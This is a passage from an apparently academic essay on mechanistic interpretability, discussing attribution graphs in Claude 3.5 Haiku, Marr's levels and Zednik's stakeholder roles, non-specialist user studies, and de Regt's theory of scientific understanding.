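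But this knowledge is partial. Virtual weights belong to the replacement model, and Ameisen and colleagues say that these weights reveal the general algorithms it uses, "though not necessarily the underlying model". The weights also leave out the attention heads that bring information about the two numbers to the equals sign. And the rule fails when an estimate is off by more than 5, because the nearest number with the right last digit is then the wrong answer. A person who fully understood the algorithm would know how precise the estimates are for each pair of numbers, and so which sums Haiku is likely to get wrong.

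### Interference

Ameisen and colleagues found these global connections hard to understand outside arithmetic, partly because of interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so what one feature writes has some overlap with what almost any other feature reads. Two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. In the smaller 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature were to features with no clear relation to games.

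Restricting the analysis to addition removed most of this clutter. For features in general, the researchers tried weighting each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average(source × target) ÷ average(target)

Here "source" and "target" are the activations of the two features, averaged over many tokens. The second factor amounts to the source's typical activation when the target is active. As an example with invented numbers, a virtual weight of 5 becomes 0 if the source is always inactive when the target is active, and a virtual weight of 0.1 becomes 3 if the source's activation is typically 30 then.

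After this adjustment, far more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the second invented case is also a problem, because many connections with tiny virtual weights came out strong. The adjustment therefore does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the results depend on the dataset used to measure which features are active together. This makes it doubtful that adjusted weights give structural transparency, since knowledge of how a network realises its algorithm shouldn't depend on which texts someone chose.

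The method also handles inhibition badly. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. If one feature reliably keeps another inactive, the two are rarely active together, and the adjustment tends to hide the connection. Single graphs also miss such connections, because by default they include only active features. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

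Outside arithmetic, there is also no way to draw an operand plot for concepts like "refusal" or "irony". Even for addition, the researchers made many labelling mistakes when they relied on ordinary text. For example, they mistook a 6 + 9 feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. Such errors would be much harder to catch in a domain without a complete list of cases.

### How much a single graph says about other prompts

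Creel's treatment of LIME suggests that the argument is too strict. She holds that LIME's list of influential words gives a type of functional transparency. If so, an attribution graph should too. The case for the graph is stronger because the graph draws on what happened inside the network, although two networks with different internal steps could still get the same graph if the replacement model were poor enough.

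A more serious objection is that mechanisms recur. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6 + 9 feature from the graph for 36+59 also active in texts without explicit sums. One was a table of astronomical observations, in which a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

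This is strong evidence that the graph for 36+59 shows something general, but the researchers learned this by looking at other texts. The original graph does not distinguish a feature that Haiku also uses for citations from one it uses only for sums.

A recurring feature doesn't always play the same role. When Haiku completes a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, as they would in a simple sum, but they also pass 9 on to later features that use it to reach 27. Prompts can also seem to share a mechanism without all having a feature in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode in all twelve graphs would suggest a shared part, even though people had grouped different features to make it each time.

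Lindsey and colleagues rightly call their case studies existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but cannot guarantee that it operates elsewhere. When they studied how Haiku plans rhymes, they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They also report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What fixed attention leaves out

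Some attribution graphs do not explain even the single run they were built from. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" straight to the output, which show that the model copied the name. They do not show why the model attended to that word rather than "visiting", which is the more interesting question. Earlier work on tiny two-layer models answered it by finding that certain attention heads attend to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could count as a step backwards on this example.

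The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified B as the right answer.

Both failures arise because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes their graphs "essentially useless". For such prompts, the conclusion that a graph gives run transparency is too optimistic.

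Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) presented a fix in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a score. The head computes this score by multiplying the residual streams at the two positions together, with fixed weights in between. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of features across the two positions. With two features at each position, there are four terms, and the researchers can see which is largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

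For "Aunt Sally", this showed that the relevant heads combine two heuristics, one for attending to any name and one for attending specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". When the researchers prevented the important heads from matching the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend to options with "correct answer" features, and moving these features to a wrong option changed the model's choice. It remains unclear how Haiku determines which option is correct, because error nodes obscure that part of the graph.

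The new graphs describe their runs much better, but they are still incomplete. A head's attention to one word depends partly on how strongly other words compete for it, and the researchers have to look for these effects by hand. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with features of the residual stream itself, so influences through the MLPs are no longer linear. They warn that this could make the results "highly 'local' to the specific input prompt". Improving run transparency may therefore make it harder to generalise to other prompts.

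Others have tried to make attention more readable. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention heads with a larger set of simpler units, and produced a full graph of this kind of repetition in a two-layer model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that uses such units to draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the network further to reduce the number of attention connections that matter, so the resulting graph describes a modified network. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to an image generator but still holds attention fixed and leaves the explanation of attention patterns to future work.

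### Comparing many prompts

These repairs don't affect the third premise, because even a complete account of one run covers only that run. To learn about the algorithm, researchers have to compare runs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* for indirect object identification, the task in which GPT-2 small has to name Mary and not John. Their method works on the original network rather than a replacement model. To find which earlier components wrote the information that made each head attend where it did, they remove contributions until the head stops attending there.

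In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on the order of the names. In one sentence, Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives a basketball to someone. The right answer, Kelly, is the second name, and four heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". A name mover head then uses this signal to find Kelly. In another sentence, about Justin and Daniel, Daniel gives away a snack, so the right answer is the first name, Justin. The same name mover head finds Justin using more general cues about repeated structure.

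This is some of the best evidence for the third premise. Someone who had traced only the sentence about Jack and Kelly might have concluded that GPT-2 small picks the second name of a pair, which would be wrong for half of the prompts. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had more clusters, which followed the wording of the sentence. So even the number of prompts needed may differ between networks.

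The comparison also shows that graphs of single prompts can together provide general knowledge. Franco and colleagues can say which parts of the circuit stay the same and which change with word order, which describes the algorithm better than either cluster does. But the method doesn't trace what led an MLP to write a signal, and a language model both wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted better than chance, but in the larger Gemma-2 2B only 31% did.

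*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar mixture of common and variable parts. It traced how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each. The graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core of features, which appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A random feature is a weak baseline, since most features are inactive on most prompts, but the result suggests that the graphs have more in common than a single graph could show.

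Even a large collection of graphs may not single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability don't guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could match the same network.

Addition may be a case of this. Ameisen and colleagues discuss Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how language models represent numbers. They described addition as several clock-like calculations with remainders, such as the remainder after dividing by 10 or by 100, which the model combines at the end. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show essentially the same method at high and low precision. Whether these are two algorithms or two descriptions of one depends on how much of the detail belongs to the algorithm rather than to the way a network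 carries it out.

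## Levels of analysis and what different stakeholders need explained

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished an algorithm from the way a system carries it out. He proposed studying any information-processing system, whether a brain or a machine, at three levels. Interpretability researchers often borrow these levels but disagree about where circuits belong. The philosopher Zednik (2019) uses them in *Solving the Black Box Problem* to work out what different people need to know about the same system.

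### Marr's cash register

One of Marr's examples is a supermarket cash register. To explain it at the computational level, we describe what it does and why that suits its purpose. The register adds, which suits its purpose partly because addition gives the same total whatever order the cashier enters the items in, as shoppers expect. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) retells this explanation from Marr.

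The algorithmic level describes how the cash register represents numbers and which steps it follows. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who recommend Marr's levels to interpretability researchers, list decimal, binary and Roman numerals as options. With decimals, the register can add the last digits first and carry to the next column when necessary. The implementational level describes the physical parts that perform these steps, such as gears in an old register and silicon in a new one.

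The same algorithm can run on very different hardware, and different algorithms can solve the same problem. Someone could therefore take a cash register apart and learn what every gear does without knowing why shops want a machine that adds. Marr likewise thought that understanding how birds fly should start with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

### Four questions and six roles

Zednik draws four questions from the three levels, because the computational level contains two. His main example is a system that a bank trains on the records of previous borrowers. Given a new applicant's income, date of birth and home address, it outputs a number called RISK.

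A what-question is about the system's overall behaviour, which Zednik writes as a function f from input states to output states. To answer it, one says which value of RISK the system gives for which inputs. A why-question is about how that behaviour fits the world. To answer it, one shows that f tracks f′, the relation between people's actual incomes, ages and addresses and their record of repaying loans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives a RISK of 0.8 to everyone who earns less than £15,000. Saying so answers the what-question. If people on such incomes really did fail to repay far more often than others, pointing out that the system has picked up this regularity answers the why-question.

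How-questions belong to the algorithmic level and concern the states between input and output. Zednik imagines that the loan system has learned categories that roughly match character traits. The system might then put an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme in a category like "foolhardy" and assign a high score, although a bank employee would have noticed nothing unusual. Where-questions belong to the implementational level and concern the physical components in which these states occur.

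The roles come from a scheme that Tomsett and colleagues published in 2018. Zednik matches them to the questions roughly as follows.

| Role | In the loan example | Main question | Something they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the details | What | Which format the date of birth must have |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides | Why | That a RISK of 0.794 means a fairly high risk of default |
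| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Why | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace with risk |
| Data-subject | Earlier borrower whose records trained the system | Why | Which of their personal data the system represents |
| Decision-subject | Current applicant | Why | Which factors contributed to the refusal |
| Creator | Engineer who builds or maintains the system | How and where | Which internal variables lead to the output |

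The match between stakeholders and questions isn't strict. An applicant may ask a where-question to find out which country's laws protect their data, and investigators of a fatal crash may need to know where in a self-driving car's hardware the last data are stored. Zednik is also inconsistent about examiners, assigning them why-questions in the main discussion but referring in the conclusion to "creators' and examiners' questions about how the system does what it does". A study of mortgage decisions suggests that the second version is probably more accurate.

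### Looking out and looking inside

Zednik explains what makes an element of a process epistemically relevant, which Humphreys had left open. An element, such as a step between input and output, is epistemically relevant to a person who knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the final output. A teller can cite the D.O.B. field, an engineer the "foolhardy" category, and an applicant their own low income. Zednik considers all of these elements equally real, but their usefulness varies from person to person.

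Making relevance depend on the person helps with Beisbart's dilemma about how finely to divide a process, because there is no longer a single correct division. But the help is limited. Zednik deliberately leaves "explain" open, so the definition provides no test of whether a person's explanation is any good.

Zednik argues that to answer why-questions, several stakeholders need to look at the environment in which the system learned and now operates, and don't need to look inside the system at all. Zednik's example is a famous, probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather, because the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that the network relies on the weather, but doesn't need to know its weights.

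This is right about what the officer needs to know, but someone may have to look inside the network to find it out. Zednik suggests that a heatmap of the pixels most responsible for the label would have shown that the label depended on the clouds. The heatmap method Zednik describes works backwards through the network's activations and weights, so an engineer using it would be looking inside the network for the officer.

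Looking only at inputs and outputs can also miss things that matter to an examiner. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Each pair had the same financial details, but one application had a name associated with Black applicants and the other a name associated with white applicants. The models approved both groups equally often. Inside Gemma 3 12B, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end. Adding this difference back in at sensitive middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction and far fewer in the other.

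Tripathy and Buckmann used strengths ranging from 5 to 40 times the average difference. At its natural size the difference had no visible effect, so the experiment doesn't show that race influenced any ordinary application. It does suggest a weakness that someone could exploit, and a second language model found prompts that made the decisions biased. An examiner would want to know this, but a refused applicant would learn little from it about their own case. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to trace the difference to particular features and couldn't, so they had no circuit to give an examiner.

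### What four people could do with one circuit

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is more likely than the addition circuit to interest people outside the field. Given a patient's reported symptoms, Haiku activates features for candidate diagnoses. These features then influence which further symptom it proposes to ask about, though the text it writes mentions neither the diagnoses nor their influence.

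This finding is most useful to developers. If Haiku produces a useless question, a developer can check whether the model's diagnosis was wrong or the diagnosis was right but the follow-up was poor. These faults need different fixes. The developer can also suppress the features for one diagnosis and see whether the question changes. Zednik expects creators to use answers to how-questions in this way.

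A safety examiner learns that an unwritten step can shape the output, so reading Haiku's answers isn't enough to find out how it reached them. But an examiner usually has to say how a system behaves across many patients, and one graph covers only one prompt. If the graph had no ethnicity feature, the examiner still couldn't rule out that the patient's ethnicity affected the question, because the influence might run through attention or sit in an error node. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) adds that mechanistic interpretability has no standard procedures for auditing its findings, and argues that without them it isn't reliable enough for governance or safety-critical use.

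For a doctor, the useful part of the circuit explanation is the name of the diagnosis. A doctor who sees that Haiku's question depends on a particular disease can compare that disease with the patient's history and may notice that it doesn't fit. Asking Haiku for its reasons would be simpler, but the reply might not match its internal computation, as when its explanation of a sum wrongly described carrying the 1. The doctor still needs medical knowledge from outside the circuit to judge whether the question is a good one.

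A circuit graph of a bank's lending model might show features for "recent change of address" and "short credit history" feeding into "unstable finances", which raises the risk score. A refused applicant who hasn't moved in ten years could use this graph to point out a mistake. An accurate list of the factors would serve almost as well, and the intermediate "unstable finances" feature would matter mainly to a lawyer or an expert who wanted to challenge the system as a whole. Neither the list nor the graph would show whether the bank's rule was fair.

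### Whether a circuit can answer a why-question

By Zednik's definitions, a circuit is mainly an answer to a how-question, the kind creators ask, since it describes states between the input and the output. But circuits seem to help answer other questions too, and may therefore be useful to other stakeholders, because researchers label features by what they represent, and these labels refer to things outside the network. If the loan system had a "foreign place of birth" feature with a strong edge to "high risk", an examiner who saw the graph would learn which fact about the applicant the system had responded to. Researchers also find the labels partly by looking outside the network, at the passages on which a feature is active.

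Still, the labels give at most half of an answer to a why-question. Zednik asks for a comparison between f and f′, and a graph contains no information about f′. This is easy to overlook with addition, because everyone knows that 36 and 59 make 95. In the loan case, nobody could tell from the graph whether foreign-born borrowers had repaid less often or, if they had, whether it was only because the bank had charged them higher interest. An examiner would need the bank's records and some knowledge of its past conduct to find out.

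The labels may also be wrong, as Ameisen and colleagues found with the 6 + 9 feature. An examiner who relied on a mistaken label would be partly wrong about why the model behaved as it did.

Zednik's wording obscures the difference between the two halves. Zednik says that decision-subjects ask why-questions, but thinks the law may entitle them to know which factors contributed to a decision, such as a low income. Which factors contributed is a fact about f. A low income could lead to a refusal even if the system had learned something false about people with low incomes. An applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" usually wants to know both what made the difference and whether it was a good reason. Labelled circuits can help identify what made the difference, and so can methods like LIME that don't examine the system's internals. Judging whether it was a good reason requires checking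 what the system learned against the world outside it.

### The level at which circuits belong

Several authors place circuits at the algorithmic level. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish work on what a network represents from work on the operations it performs, and put circuit discovery in the second group. They assign both kinds of work to Marr's level of representations and algorithms.

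Holtzman and Tan (2025) disagree in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, where they defend prompting, the study of a model through its inputs and outputs, as a science in its own right. They argue that prompting is best at revealing what models can do and why, while mechanistic interpretability "shines at the implementation level". Ku and colleagues also list circuits under implementation, and He and colleagues find in their survey that most interpretability research has concentrated on that level.

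The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Holtzman and Tan also say that the two approaches meet at the algorithmic level, where mechanistic work can in principle identify the computations that carry out an algorithm. One of their examples of success at the implementation level is a study of small transformers that perform modular addition. Researchers found that these networks turn addition into rotation around a circle, so the study surely describes an algorithm as well.

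People mean different things by "implementation". For Zednik, where-questions are about hardware. An attention head isn't a piece of hardware, since the same network can run on many kinds of chip, so a circuit made of heads would belong to the algorithmic level. Davies and Khakzar allow a "physical or software medium", which would let weights and heads count as implementation. Ku and colleagues compare the units of a network with neurons in a brain. If the comparison holds, a circuit in a language model corresponds to a neural pathway in an animal.

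Sorting the claims in a circuit study by level is more helpful than assigning the whole study to one level. The claim that Haiku combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit is algorithmic. The claim that a particular feature active on the equals sign responds to 6 + 9 locates part of that algorithm in the network, so it is implementational in the looser sense. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* requires a satisfactory explanation to include both kinds of claim and calls them the "what" and the "where", although its "what" is an algorithm and so corresponds to Zednik's "how".

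A list of every calculation a network performs on one input would be an explanation at the implementational level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that every network has such an explanation, which amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output but isn't concise or illuminating.

The choice of level affects how widely a finding applies. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether networks trained on the same kind of modular addition (addition with remainders) all learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed up levels, and reports a single abstract algorithm behind circuits that look different. An examiner who knows an algorithm that many networks share can look for it in the next model, whereas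 knowing only which parts carry it out in one model may be useless after retraining.

The level also determines what evidence researchers need. They can test many algorithmic claims through behaviour alone. Wang and colleagues needed only prompts for their test with an extra mention of Mary, but they had to intervene inside the network to show that particular heads detect the repeated name. The question of level therefore matters to Holtzman and Tan, because if circuit research is mostly about implementation, much is left for prompting to explain.

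Marr's levels may not separate cleanly in trained networks. The paper on modular addition, for example, calls the shared procedure an algorithm but places it at Marr's computational level. Unlike the cash register's algorithm, which an engineer chose, a trained network's algorithm is learned, and researchers usually infer it from the network's parts. Mistakes about the parts can then lead to mistakes about the algorithm. Ku and colleagues also note that learned algorithms aren't obviously located in any particular place.

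Zednik could reply that brain scientists face the same difficulty, because the steps in a model of the mind often don't match individual brain regions, and that they still find the levels useful. This reply defends the levels well as a way to sort questions, but it gives less support to the idea that researchers can study one level and ignore the others.

### Overlapping roles, differing people and rights

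The roles also overlap. At a small bank, the employee who types in the application may also decide on it. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports, based on interviews with stakeholders, that people adopted the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles they didn't have. A loan officer who expects an angry phone call, for example, will want to know what the applicant will ask.

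Zednik can answer that the questions remain distinct even if one person asks several of them. That seems correct, but a person's role is a weaker guide to what they need when they may ask several questions, and it would often be better to ask them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) concludes that researchers should say who can act on a finding, what that person could do with it, and where it plausibly applies. It also treats explanations as a way for people in different roles to communicate, since a clinician's complaint about an unreliable explanation may lead an engineer to a fault in the system.

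People in the same role also differ. Zednik admits in a footnote that background, training and preferences affect which explanations someone can understand, but sets the matter aside. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) objects to treating "the clinician" as a single kind of user. A defender of the roles could say that the role determines what an explanation has to contain, while the individual's background affects only how to present it. This works well for a teller who needs to know a date format, but less well for circuits, because many people in a role may lack the skills to use even a well-presented explanation in terms of features.

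The most serious objection is that defining needs by role leaves out values and rights. Zednik derives what stakeholders need to know from what they must do in their roles, but a refused applicant has hardly anything to do and can do it without knowing the reason for the refusal. Zednik fills the gap with European data protection law, while noting that scholars dispute whether it contains a right to explanation. The argument for limiting applicants to why-questions is based on ownership, since applicants own their personal data and the company owns the structures that process it. But an applicant who suspects discrimination may need to know how the system works to prove it, whoever owns the system.

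Designers must also choose whose needs come first, and Marr's levels cannot settle that choice. In the medical case that *Beyond Technocratic XAI* discusses, a designer who builds explanations for the clinician may leave the patient with none, although the decision affects the patient most. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that regulators and auditors may demand formal, rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

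Zednik would probably reply that the framework describes what each explanation must contain, and that who is entitled to one is a question for law and ethics. Zednik also suggests that some applicants may have to rely on expert witnesses to understand the system for them. This could protect the applicants' rights, but they still wouldn't understand the system themselves.

### Studies of non-specialists

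Recent studies offer some evidence on whether people outside the field benefit from looking inside a model, though none gave participants an attribution graph. The closest, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), presents a tool that shows which tokens the residual stream is nearest to at each layer and position. Users can drag an activation from one prompt to another and see what changes. If they move the right one from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the Colosseum, the model outputs that the Colosseum is in Paris. Wang and colleagues used the same basic kind of intervention to find their circuit.

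The study's 61 participants had no background in AI. After a guided session, those who used PatchLens answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, while those who used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a transformer works, averaged 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so either tool could teach more, but a sizeable advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. The study didn't test participants beforehand or include a group without a tool, so it can't show how much either group learned.

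The questions also covered only what both tools could teach, such as the fact that a model produces text one token at a time. They didn't test whether someone could explain a particular output, which intervening on a model ought to help with. PatchLens users may at least have been trying to do this, since 21 of the 32 wrote their own prompts from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 in the other group.

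An earlier workshop shows that such users can have trouble generalizing from what they find. Thirteen philosophy graduate students examined a model's intermediate layers, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:", and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. People who study single attribution graphs face the same problem. Researchers solve it by comparing many prompts, but Lincroft and colleagues found that beginners struggle to do this.

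In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half of them saw a chart of traits such as empathy and sycophancy, with scores computed from the model's activations. Those who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, but they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but this was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and only just significant, so it may be due to chance.

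Another result fits Zednik's view that people who make decisions want to look out at the world. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 crowdworkers checked facts with the help of an AI system. They overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not they had seen an explanation and whether or not the system's advice was correct. Fact-checking is a favourable case for looking out, though, because the relevant part of the world is on the screen, whereas a loan officer has no document that shows whether the applicant will repay.

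Which explanations help people depends partly on what kind of expertise they have. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier study of 36 people who used a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts benefited from explanations of the learning process, while the other participants preferred a simplified model of the whole system.

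Medical knowledge can be enough if researchers have already labelled the features. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical search system, five medical experts read descriptions of features and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers chose the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so a typical feature would probably be harder to judge. The experts also judged only single features, and it remains to be tested whether doctors who know the features make better use of the search results.

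## Intelligibility and the concepts specialists use to read circuits

An attribution graph means more to a researcher who reads such graphs every week than to a doctor or a loan officer. The difference is partly knowledge and partly skill. Skill is central to the theory of scientific understanding that the philosopher of science Henk de Regt developed, mainly from the history of physics. His account suits circuit research because it makes understanding depend on what people can do with a theory as well as on what the theory contains.

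### De Regt's theory

The core idea, which goes back to *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003; journal publication 2005), is that scientists gain understanding from theories that are intelligible to them, and which theories are intelligible can change over time. Philosophers had disagreed about whether explanations give understanding by tracing causes or by bringing many facts under a few principles. De Regt and Dieks held that both can work, depending on the context.

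According to de Regt's 2017 book, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) still uses this criterion. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, objects that the existence of an explanation can't be enough, because somebody also has to grasp it. An attribution graph that nobody has read would be a good example of an explanation that nobody has grasped.

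Intelligibility, in de Regt's sense, is the value scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use. These qualities might include simplicity, an appeal to causes, or a subject that can be pictured. Scientists use a theory by building models of particular phenomena with it, which takes judgement about what to simplify and what to leave out. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity* (2018) describes the skills involved as tacit knowledge, which scientists acquire through education and practice and can't replace with strict rules. A theory can therefore be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another.

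De Regt offers an objective test for intelligibility, which might otherwise seem a matter of taste. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

De Regt and Dieks illustrate the test with the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a huge number of molecules flying about in a container. Each molecule that bounces off a wall pushes on it, and these pushes together make up the pressure. As the textbook chapter *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* explains, more molecules mean more collisions and so a higher pressure. If we heat the gas, the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. It also rises if we squeeze the gas into a smaller space, because the molecules reach the walls sooner. The theory has an exact formula as well:

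pressure × volume = ⅓ × number of molecules × mass of one molecule × average of (speed²)

We can tell which way the pressure will change without the formula, but we need it, or some equivalent reasoning, to find out by how much. For example, if every molecule moved twice as fast, the pressure would be four times as high.

A picture of this kind helps many scientists, but de Regt doesn't think every intelligible theory needs one. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) summarises his account of the 1920s debates about quantum mechanics, in which Erwin Schrödinger held that only theories we can visualise in space and time are intelligible. Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics offered nothing to visualise, but Wolfgang Pauli believed that physicists would find it intelligible once they were familiar with it.

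De Regt and colleagues now stress that passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and that the test suits quantitative theories best. Lawler points out that the test therefore can't establish that a theory is unintelligible, since the theory may be intelligible even to people who fail. Lawler also thinks that recognising consequences is a sign that someone can use a theory, not a condition for being able to use it. For circuit research, this means that successful predictions are evidence of understanding, but a failed prediction doesn't show that understanding is absent.

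Astrophysics has perhaps the most in common with circuit research of the nine disciplines that de Regt and colleagues survey. Astrophysicists who simulate a star know the physics they put into the program, but they may not see which of their assumptions shaped the result. The simulation becomes intelligible to them when they do. Some do this by imagining how the star evolves, and others prefer a mathematical derivation. People who study neural networks are in a similar position, except that nobody chose the network's assumptions.

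### Knowing an explanation and being able to use it

De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that understanding is a skill, not a kind of knowledge. Kareem Khalifa disagrees and holds that understanding why something happens means knowing a correct explanation of it. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, explain that on Khalifa's account a person minimally understands why P if they believe that Q explains P and this belief is approximately true. For the explanation to be correct, Q must be approximately true, make a difference to P, fit any reasonable requirements about what exists, and meet the standards of the field.

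Beyond this minimum, understanding comes in degrees. On Khalifa's view, people understand P better if they grasp more of its correct explanations and of the relations between them, or if their grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. According to Khalifa, scientists gain such knowledge by considering several plausible explanations, comparing them using accepted methods and evidence, and adjusting their beliefs to the outcome (Höhl 2024, *Scientific Understanding*).

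Michael Strevens similarly holds that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. In his theory, a good explanation also leaves out whatever made no difference to the outcome.

Alison Hills thinks that people understand why something is so only if they can follow an explanation of it, give that explanation in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. She thinks knowing the explanation is not enough, because a person can learn it from an expert without being able to use it.

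Suppose a manager has read that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. If this is approximately right, the manager has minimal understanding in Khalifa's sense, even if they cannot read an attribution graph. To understand it better, the manager would need to know the evidence against alternatives, such as that Haiku carries the 1 or has memorised the whole sum. On Khalifa's view, circuit researchers should therefore compare their circuit with serious rivals and explain how its pathways fit together.

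Strevens would ask whether the circuit is correct and whether it contains only what made a difference. He should welcome the practice of pruning graphs and merging features that differ only in irrelevant ways.

Hills would give the manager a new problem, such as 26 + 69. The manager should be able to say that Haiku will probably use the same step for 6 and 9 but estimate the sum from features for different numbers. For 36 + 58, the manager should expect Haiku not to use that step and the answer to end in 4. To give readers this ability, a circuit study has to explain which parts of the circuit depend on which parts of the prompt.

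De Regt would be more interested in the concepts behind the explanation, and in whether the manager can use the idea of a feature to predict what would happen if someone suppressed one, or to start explaining some other behaviour. Very few people outside the field could do this.

The demands for intelligibility and truth can conflict. A researcher might predict experiments well with a theory of features that later turns out to be false. De Regt could still credit the researcher with understanding, but Khalifa and Strevens could not, unless the explanation was at least approximately true. Hubert and Malfatti think both sides are partly right. They mention the criticism that Khalifa neglects scientists' practical skills, but find that de Regt overemphasises those skills. Their five conditions for ideal understanding include both intelligibility and sufficient truth. Circuit researchers can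 accept these two conditions without settling the dispute, because perturbation experiments are relevant to both.

### The specialists' toolkit

De Regt's criterion requires a theory, and circuit research has nothing as well developed as the kinetic theory of gases. But the theory doesn't have to be complete or explicit. Höhl explains that de Regt follows Ronald Giere in treating a collection of principles as a theory if they guide observation, experiment and model building.

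Circuit tracing has such principles. A network's activity at any moment is roughly a sum of a few features from a very large set, each feature represents something, and features strengthen or weaken later ones. Anyone who has learned these principles can reason about a network much as one reasons about molecules in a container. If we suppress a feature, the features it supports should weaken, and those it inhibits may become active.

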